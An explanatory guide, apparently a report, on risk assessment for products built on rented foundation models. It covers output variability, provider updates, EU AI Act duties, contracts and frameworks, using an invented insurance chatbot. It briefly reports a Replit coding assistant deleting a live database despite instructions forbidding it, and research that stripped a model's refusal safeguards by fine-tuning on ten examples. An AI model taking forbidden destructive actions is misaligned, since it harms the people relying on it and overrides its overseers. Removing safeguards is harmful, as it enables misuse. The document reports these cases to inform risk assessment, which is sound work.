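# Risk assessment for products built on foundation models: how deep, how often and by whom

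## Products built on foundation models and why their behaviour varies

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as summarising text or writing code. EU law calls it a "general-purpose AI model". Developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Many organisations therefore rent access to a model from its provider, the company that trained it, and build their own product on top. An organisation that does this is a builder. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system under its own authority, and is often also the builder.

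A model is different from the product built on it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Two products can also share one model. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten systems and counted ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot separately, although both ran on GPT-5.2, because their interfaces and configurations differ.

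In an invented example, a home insurer puts an assistant on its website that uses the policy documents to answer customers' questions about their cover. It handles 20,000 conversations a day and cannot accept or pay claims. The failure to watch for is a false statement that a loss is covered, because a customer who relies on it may order repairs and then have the claim refused. The failure rate is the share of conversations (or of single outputs) that contain a defined failure like this one. At a rate of one conversation in 1,000, 20 conversations a day contain a false statement of cover, or about 7,300 a year. At one in 10,000, there are still two a day.

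### What the builder adds

Between the customer and the model sit several layers that the builder controls.

| Layer | What it is | In the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that go to the model with every request | "Answer only from the policy documents" |
| Retrieved documents | Text that search software finds and adds to the question | Clauses from the customer's policy |
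| Tools | Functions that the model's output can set off | A lookup of which policy the customer holds |
| Filters | Software that checks questions or answers and blocks some | A block on replies with another customer's details |
| Interface | What the user sees and can do | A chat window with a link to the clause |
| Human review | People who check answers or take over | Staff who step in when a customer asks for a person |

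Human review scales worse than the other layers. At three minutes each, reading all 20,000 conversations would take 1,000 hours of work every day, so staff can read only a fraction of them.

Any of these layers can change how the product behaves while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes an example. Anthropic provides the Claude models and also builds Claude Code, a coding assistant that users had complained was getting worse. The company traced the complaints to three changes in the product: it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for an hour, and a new line in the system prompt capped the length of replies. The API, through which other companies use the same models, was unaffected. Several weeks of internal testing had found no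 problem with the line about length, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a 3% drop.

### Why nobody can predict every output

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

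p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with made-up numbers for a customer-support system that has four possible next steps. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the same message usually leads to a lookup but leads to a denial about one time in fifty. If each of the insurer's 20,000 daily conversations included one choice with these odds, the system would pick the least likely option about 380 times a day. Halving the temperature raises the probability of a lookup to 87%, and doubling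 it lowers that probability to 45%.

Builders can set the temperature to zero so that the software always takes the top-scoring token. This removes the random draw, but on ordinary servers the output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

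The same prompt can produce different answers because of rounding. A server processes many people's requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines made all 1,000 answers identical by fixing the order, but a speed test on a smaller model then took 42 seconds, compared with 26 with the standard software. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the problem as present in production systems. A builder who rents a model usually can't control any of this, and even a repeatable system could give the same wrong answer each time.

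It would also still receive questions that nobody had tested. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of 20 tokens. They are counting outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to questions. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any tester to list.

**Wording.** Two customers can ask the same thing in different words and get different answers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in standard multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The most damaging typo or spacing change lowered accuracy, averaged over six tests, by about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively. Newer models have since replaced both, and another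 language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them tidier than what customers type, so the finding that wording affects accuracy is more reliable than the size of the drops.

Retrieval is a second way that wording can affect an answer, because a reworded question can bring up different passages. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) compared the websites that models cited for a question and for its paraphrase. With the Gemini models, the two sets of sites differed for every pair. The insurer's assistant searches a small collection of policies rather than the open web, so its sources can vary much less. But a customer who writes "escape of water" and one who writes "my ceiling is dripping" may still get answers based on different clauses.

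**Long conversations.** *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Fifteen models averaged about 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces. Their best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between best and worst runs grew because the models filled in missing details with guesses, answered too early and built later replies on the early answer. Those models are now old. More recently, *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions and found average losses of up to 30% when the possible answers arrived over several turns.

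Customers with insurance questions often mention an important fact only after the assistant has answered. For example, a customer asks whether the policy covers water damage, and the assistant says yes. Three messages later, the customer mentions that the house has been empty since spring. If the policy excludes empty houses, the assistant has to retract its answer.

**Tools.** A few different tokens often change only the wording of a plain chatbot's reply. When the output triggers a tool, they can turn an order lookup into an escalation, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. The result of that action feeds into the next step, so two runs that start identically can end very differently. The data behind a tool also changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recall that a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite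 instructions forbidding it. They also tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability, which includes behaving the same way on repeated runs, had improved much less than accuracy. A builder therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be proportionately more reliable.

A provider can change a model while its name in the builder's code stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers update a model's weights (its learned numbers), safety policies and servers without changing the endpoint, the address where a product sends its requests. It calls the unintended effects on products "behavioral drift".

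Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to measure how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints and recorded the probabilities of the first token returned. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, just under one per endpoint per year of observation. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and none occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new server set-up, and none of the providers they asked confirmed a particular change.

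Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* recounts how a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software in August 2025 made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's stated practice is to change a model's weights only when it also changes the version number, and nothing in the case suggests that it broke that rule. For a builder, it may not matter much whether the weights or the serving software changed, since customers still got worse answers under the same model name. Provider updates are one reason to reassess a product that has already passed a risk assessment.

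### The risk of a model and the risk of a product

Whether this variation does harm depends on the use. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) note that a mistake in the summary of a film review for private reading hardly matters, while the same kind of mistake in the summary of a legal contract may be serious. They add that in a brainstorming session it may not matter at all whether the output is true. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out that harm also depends on what the software around a model can do, since the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system with permission to write to a database.

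Suppose the insurer's marketing team drafts slogans with the same model that runs the assistant. Someone reads twenty of them, rejects one that mentions a non-existent award, and keeps the best. In the assistant, the same tendency to invent things produces a promise of cover that the policy does not contain, and it goes straight to a customer with a flooded kitchen. The two uses could have the same error rate, but they differ in who reads the output, what they do next, and whether anyone checks it first.

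Model risk is the harm that a model's own properties could contribute to in any product. Product risk is the harm that can come from one particular use of the model, with its layers, its users and their circumstances. The builder's layers can raise or lower product risk. For example, a link to the relevant clause lets a careful customer catch a mistake, but a tool that pays claims would act on the mistake and make a wrong payment. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

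The distinction also saves work. Piorkowski and colleagues argue that when an organisation reuses a model, earlier findings about it can carry over, so that only the new use and its context need assessing. But while a provider can test its model for invented facts in general, it cannot test whether the insurer's assistant reads the insurer's exclusions correctly, because the provider has never seen those exclusions.

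### Evaluation and risk assessment

An evaluation is a test that measures how a model or product behaves. A risk assessment is the whole process of identifying what can go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad it is, and deciding what to do about it. People often use the words interchangeably, so an organisation may run a set of tests, get a good score and mistakenly believe it has assessed its risks.

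Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. An evaluation mostly helps to estimate the likelihood. If the insurer's tests find a failure rate of one in 1,000, multiplying that rate by the exposure, which is the assistant's daily traffic, gives 20 false promises a day. The impact depends on things no test of the assistant can measure, such as the size of the losses, how many customers act on the answer before they speak to a person, and whether the insurer will honour what its assistant told them. Someone then has to decide whether to launch, add a safeguard or drop the idea.

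A good average score can hide rare but severe harm. Rabanser and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look respectable once averaged in. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. A benchmark, which is a standard test used on many models, also does not show which risks matter for a given product, so the insurer can learn almost nothing from a general-knowledge score about how a model handles empty houses.

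Before the assistant goes live, the insurer has to decide who assesses what, since another company trained the model and keeps changing it. The insurer also has to decide how deeply to assess a product that gives information about cover but cannot pay a claim, and when to assess it again, because the model and the layers around it will change after the tests.

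## Who must assess what: model providers, product builders and deployers

The insurer cannot inspect the data used to train its model, and the model provider cannot see what a customer does after reading an answer. Each company has to assess the risks it can see and tell the others about those it cannot reduce alone. For a product like the insurer's assistant, the main risks divide roughly as follows.

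| Risk | Who can see it | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents facts | Provider, in general tests; builder, in tests on its own documents | Provider, through training; builder, through retrieval, prompt and filters |
| The assistant misreads an exclusion | Builder, which has the policy wording and staff who understand it | Builder |
| Someone uses the assistant to get help with a crime | Provider, which sees attempts across many products | Provider, through refusal training and its own filters; builder, by restricting topics |
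| One customer's details reach another | Builder, which connected the customer database | Builder, by limiting what the lookup tool returns |
| The model changes under the same name | Provider; the builder notices only if it repeats its tests | Provider, by giving notice; builder, by retesting |
| A customer orders repairs because of a wrong answer | Deployer, through complaints and refused claims | Deployer, by deciding how staff treat such claims; builder, through the interface |

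A provider with many customers knows little about any one product. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that a company selling access through an API may find it impossible to monitor every use, and may not know how even a handful of customers have integrated its system. (The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank on regulation that had input on the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

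The insurer is both builder and deployer, but its knowledge is split between departments. The product team has the prompt and the test results, while the claims handlers hear from customers who relied on a wrong answer. If the product team does the assessment alone, it will probably underestimate the last risk in the table.

### What EU law requires of each company

The EU AI Act uses "provider" more broadly than engineers do. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 25* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The company that trained the model is therefore a model provider, and the insurer is a system provider, or "downstream provider". The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

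**Model providers.** Article 53 requires them to write documentation for downstream providers, keep it up to date and make it available. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page gives the reason: builders need a good understanding of a model both to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. The minimum contents are on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into
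- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date, the distribution methods and any relevant software versions
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed for integration, such as instructions and tools
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training and testing data, and how the provider selected them

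This list does not include test results. *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, places the results of a model's evaluation in a separate file, which the provider must show to the authorities on request. Annex XII does not mention known failure modes or advance notice of changes either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the documentation should allow builders to understand a model's "capabilities and limitations", so a builder can argue that the duty goes further than the list. But that argument could fail, so a builder that needs test results should ask for them in the contract.

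Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Providers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to giving downstream providers the relevant information, according to ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*.

**Deployers.** Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems, which are classified mainly by what they are for. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Deployers must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives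 before using such a system at the workplace. If a system makes or helps to make decisions about people, such as in recruitment, the deployer generally has to tell those people that it is being used. Deployers must also monitor the system and report incidents, with a special rule for financial institutions.

### How a builder becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Most of the Act's heavier duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system, and a company can become a provider without training a model. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

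Schnurr illustrates the change of purpose with a firm that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prompt template, sends them to the system through an API, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Filtering job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, so the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the model and the chat system was not high-risk when the firm licensed it.

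From then on, the firm has to manage the tool's risks, govern its data, write the technical documentation, provide for human oversight, show that the tool is accurate and robust, and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A retailer that buys the tool is the deployer and has to tell applicants about it and give someone the authority to overrule a ranking. If the firm uses the tool for its own hiring, it has both sets of duties.

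A firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on a bare model instead of a finished chat system has the same duties, but for a slightly different reason. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), a company that integrates someone else's model into its own system and places that system on the market may be the system's provider in any case.

In Schnurr's next, harder case, a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and HR staff start using it to summarise CVs. Some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees, although people still do the ranking. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems. Until there is guidance, an employer can avoid the problem by telling staff not to use the assistant to compare applicants, and checking that they don't. The rule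 fits even less well when an assistant can plan and use tools, because it may start doing high-risk work that nobody decided to give it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote the original provider's duties in Article 25. When a system gets a new provider in one of these ways, the original provider must cooperate and, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This is considerably more than Annex XII offers. However, these duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

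Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including AI models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Schnurr pointed out in June 2026 that the article had no opt-out for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses, and the wording adopted in July still has none, so it remains uncertain what such a supplier owes a builder that ignores the ban. The amendment also makes breaches of both duties subject to fines. The Act provides for voluntary model contract terms, which must be free of charge, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

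### When changing the model makes the builder a model provider

A builder can also take on the duties of a model provider by changing the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

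Builders often don't know that figure, because providers need not tell them. If a builder cannot estimate it either, the guidelines substitute fixed thresholds, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22

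Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of past conversations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^7) = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 1/1,000 of the lower threshold and about 1/100,000 of the higher one. System prompts, retrieved documents and filters don't count, because they don't train the model.

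The Commission made the test relative because the same extra data takes more computation to learn in a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A company whose modification reaches it has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for that category. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

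The two tests are independent. The CV-ranking firm used no training computation but still became the provider of a high-risk system, so a builder that checks only the one-third threshold could wrongly conclude that it has no serious duties.

### When the rules apply

Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but many guides still give the old date.

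| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duties, including documentation for builders |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers; transparency rules for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Model providers' duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
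| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices |

The regulation postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 25 and 26, so the CV-ranking firm has until 2 December 2027 to comply. If it launches its tool before then, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to the tool only once the firm significantly changes the design. That gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave a system alone, which is an odd incentive for products whose underlying model keeps changing. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

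The postponement does not help the insurer much. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) points out that the chatbot rules in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, even though the high-risk penalties are on hold. Customers must therefore be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

### What usage policies and contracts shift to the builder

A provider's usage policy may be stricter than the law. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including insurance, without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 listed decisions about property insurance cover among its high-risk uses. For advice or decisions that directly affect consumers in those areas, it required a qualified professional to review the output first. Providers revise these policies, so a builder has to check the current version.

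A clause like Anthropic's could rule out the insurer's product. The assistant does not accept claims, and the insurer could argue that explaining a policy is not a decision about cover. But if the provider disagreed, staff would have to read every answer before a customer saw it, which is impractical with this much traffic. The insurer should get the provider's answer in writing before it builds anything.

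Commercial terms usually make the builder responsible for checking that outputs suit its use, and tend to limit the provider's liability, often to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the insurer pays the provider one cent per conversation, or €73,000 a year. If one conversation in 1,000 misinforms a customer, that is 7,300 customers a year. If one in a hundred of them spends €2,000 on repairs that the policy does not cover, the losses come to €146,000, twice the cap. To recover anything, the insurer would also have to show that the provider was liable, which is difficult when the contract makes the insurer responsible for checking the outputs.

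### Who answers to the customer: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A contract between a builder and a provider doesn't bind the customer, who hasn't signed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether the airline was responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

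Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

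The tribunal's reasoning about the link matters most for the insurer. Air Canada said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The insurer would therefore be rash to count on its assistant's link to the relevant clause as a legal defence.

The case suggests that a company will have trouble blaming its own software when a customer complains, but the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and an insurer in Europe would face different law. The decision also leaves open whether a builder could recover its losses from a model provider, because no provider was involved and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

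### What a system card can and cannot establish

Builders often get evidence about a model from its system card, a report the provider usually publishes at release to describe the model's tests and safeguards. A card can show which tests the provider ran, on which version, and with what results. It is particularly useful for dangers that few builders could test for well themselves, such as the model helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

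A model card cannot show that a product works, because the provider tested the model with its own prompts and settings, and without the insurer's documents, lookup tool or filters. A card for the Claude models, for example, would have contained no sign of the trouble with Claude Code, which came from changes to the product. A card also describes the model at the time of testing, and the provider may have changed its serving software or filters since.

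A card is most useful as a source of ideas for tests. If it reports that a model tends to answer even when the supplied documents don't contain the answer, the insurer can remove the clause on empty houses from a test policy and then ask about empty houses.

Outside checks on providers may soon become more common. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Such an audit could make a provider's statements about its own controls more credible, but it would not cover the insurer's assistant.

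The remaining gaps are for the builder to ask about, preferably before it signs:

- Which exact version will answer our requests, can we stay on it, and how much notice will we get before you retire it?
- What can you change without changing the version name, and will you tell us when you do?
- How did this version perform at answering from supplied documents, and which failures do you already know about?
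- Does your usage policy allow this product, and does anyone have to review its answers?
- How long do you keep our customers' conversations, where, and do you train on them?
- Are we allowed to attack the system ourselves to test it?
- Whom do we call when something goes wrong, and how quickly will you tell us about faults on your side?
- If our product becomes high-risk, will you sign the agreement that Article 25(4) requires?

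Large providers may refuse to negotiate with a small builder and send only a link to their documentation. The builder should then record what it couldn't find out and test for it where possible. If a provider won't give notice of changes, for instance, the builder will have to rerun its own tests more often.

### The dispute over regulating downstream developers

Policy researchers disagree about how much risk assessment the law should require of companies that adapt models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) makes the best argument for regulating them, which is that modifying a model can make it more capable or weaken its safeguards, so rules for the original developer may achieve little. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's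 resistance to harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 US cents. That model is long out of date, and providers have since had time to improve their checks on fine-tuning. But nobody can apply such checks to a model that people download and modify on their own machines.

The best argument against regulating downstream developers directly is that they are numerous, varied and increasing, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, so the rules could be hard to enforce and could discourage useful products. Schnurr adds that companies may stop improving their systems for fear of a new round of compliance if the law treats too many updates as substantial modifications. Alternatives to direct regulation include making the original developer restrict what others can modify, clarifying how liability law applies, and publishing voluntary guidance.

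Much depends on whether the original developer keeps any control after handing the model over. A developer that hosts the model can inspect fine-tuning data and cut off a customer, but one that has published the weights can do neither. Williams and colleagues expect rules for original developers to be necessary, and think rules for downstream developers may also be justified where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

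The two sides are partly talking about different harms. The EU's one-third threshold looks poorly suited to stopping someone from stripping a model's safeguards and using it for a cyberattack, because training on ten examples can remove the safeguards with a minute fraction of the original computation. The Commission calls the threshold indicative and says it may change. But a product might also falsely promise insurance cover because its builder connected the wrong policy documents, and no rule for model providers could prevent that. For such harms, it makes more sense to regulate by purpose, as Article 25 does, and to hold the builder liable.

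### Responsibilities for the insurer's assistant

The assistant explains home insurance and does not price policies or decide claims, so it probably falls outside the high-risk category. Articles 25 and 26 would then not apply. The insurer still has duties under Article 50 and under Article 4, which since the July amendment requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The insurer's other duties come from contracts, data protection law and its liability to customers.

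| Task | Who does it | Main reason | What the insurer keeps on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and document the model in general | Model provider | Article 53 | Documentation, system card and version name |
| Confirm that the usage policy allows the assistant | Insurer's legal team | Contract | The provider's written answer |
| Test answers against the real policy wording | Product team, with claims handlers | Liability for wrong answers | Test questions and results |
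| Restrict what the lookup tool can return | Product team | Data protection law | Access rules and tests of them |
| Tell customers that they are talking to AI, and mark generated text | Product team | Article 50 | A copy of the notice and the marking method |
| Train the staff who take over conversations | Head of customer service | Article 4 | Training records |
| Detect changes in the model | Provider gives notice if the contract requires it; product team repeats its tests | Contract | Notices and dated test results |
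| Decide whether to honour a wrong answer | Head of claims | Liability for wrong answers | A written rule, agreed before launch |
| Accept or reject the residual risk | A named executive | The insurer's own governance | A signed decision with reasons |

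## Assessment frameworks and what they ask for

The insurer has divided up the tasks but still needs a method for the assessment itself. Several public bodies publish such methods, usually called frameworks. They are voluntary, so a private builder can generally choose among them. The best known is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A 2024 NIST supplement with the same main title, usually called AI 600-1, covers generative AI.

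The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers effects on people. It belongs to a family that includes ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems, and ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a testing guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, in January 2026. The UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* in September 2026.

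| Framework | Who it is for | What the organisation has at the end | Can it get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework with AI 600-1 | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Its own selection of actions and the records they produce, in no set form | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want one system for managing all their AI | Policies, roles, controls and audit records | Yes |
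| ISO/IEC 23894 | Organisations that manage AI risks | Risk assessments and plans for treating the risks | No, it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | A written impact assessment, for which there is a template | No, it is guidance |
| UK *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | Project teams in government departments and other public bodies | A workbook of scored risks and a monitoring dashboard | No |
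| IMDA kit | Developers, testers and compliance staff working on language-model applications | Test results set against pass marks | No |

An auditor certifying an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001 checks how it runs its AI work, not whether the insurer's assistant reads an exclusion correctly. The certificate may cover only part of the organisation, so a builder that sees one on a model provider's website should check its scope.

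### NIST's four functions and the rented model

NIST divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and how much risk the organisation will tolerate, and applies to all its AI work. The other three can apply to a single system. "Map" means establishing what the system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing for those risks and tracking them, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them and doing it.

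AI 600-1 fits these functions to generative models. NIST names twelve risks:

- information that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, or outputs that are too uniform
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much
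- damage to information integrity, such as disinformation
- weaknesses in information security
- breaches of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning parts from suppliers that nobody has vetted properly

About 35 pages of suggested actions follow, each labelled with the risks it addresses. A builder should not try to do them all, and NIST notes that not every action is relevant to every organisation. AI 600-1 concentrates on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from). Many of the actions therefore concern the origin of images and text, which matters less to the insurer than whether its answers are right.

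The actions on third parties are the most useful part for a company that rents its model.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.6-003 | List the underlying model, its version and the means of access | Record the exact version name and endpoint |
| GV-6.1-006 | Put clauses in contracts that allow evaluation of a supplier's processes | Ask to see how the provider tests a new version |
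| GV-6.2-006 | Test fallbacks, which may be manual | Switch the assistant off for an hour and see what customers do |
| GV-6.2-007 | Settle liability for incidents and changes, and ask for notice of serious incidents | Negotiate notice of faults, and check the cap on damages |
| MP-4.1-007 | Re-evaluate third-party models after fine-tuning or enhancing them | Test the model again once it is connected to the policy documents |

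The fallback takes more planning than the table indicates, because staff could not handle 20,000 conversations a day if the provider's service failed. The insurer would need a plain page with the policy documents and a callback queue for urgent cases.

NIST is revising its 2023 framework. According to NIST's website, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page described version 1.0 as "being revised" and announced a concept note, dated 7 April, for a separate profile on critical infrastructure. In August, the website still listed the revised version as a work in progress.

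Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The next day, NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title but still listed the framework under the old name.

Until a new version appears, a builder should use version 1.0 and record the version number. The topics the White House wants removed overlap with three of the twelve risks in AI 600-1 (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts), so those parts could change too. The parts on confabulation and suppliers, which matter most to the insurer, look less likely to change.

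### How the ISO/IEC standards fit together

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular checks an organisation uses to control its AI work. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ordinary risk management to AI. ISO/IEC 42005 is narrower and covers how a system could affect individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC intends organisations to use the results of this assessment when applying the other two standards, and ISO/IEC 42005 has an annex on using it with each.

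If the insurer's assistant wrongly promises cover and a customer spends €2,000 on repairs, the insurer has a small dispute, but the customer may have lost all their savings. An assessment that counts only the insurer's losses would rank this risk too low.

A written assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 describes the system, its data and models, where it will operate, who it may affect, how it may benefit or harm them, and the measures in response. It also covers failures and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The standard's final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines this as use that the developer did not intend but that results from readily predictable behaviour.

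The draft also has a "restricted use" category for uses that laws, internal policies or contracts constrain. The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk under EU law, but it may still belong in this category because the model provider's usage policy may limit advice about insurance.

### One risk under NIST and under ISO/IEC 42005

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the customer with the empty house that water damage is covered.

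Under the NIST framework and its profile, the insurer would begin with "govern". It would name the person who can stop the assistant, set the highest failure rate it would accept at launch, and plan how to switch the assistant off. To "map" the risk, the product team would write down that customers may act on an answer without speaking to anyone. It would then estimate how often this failure happens and how much it costs.

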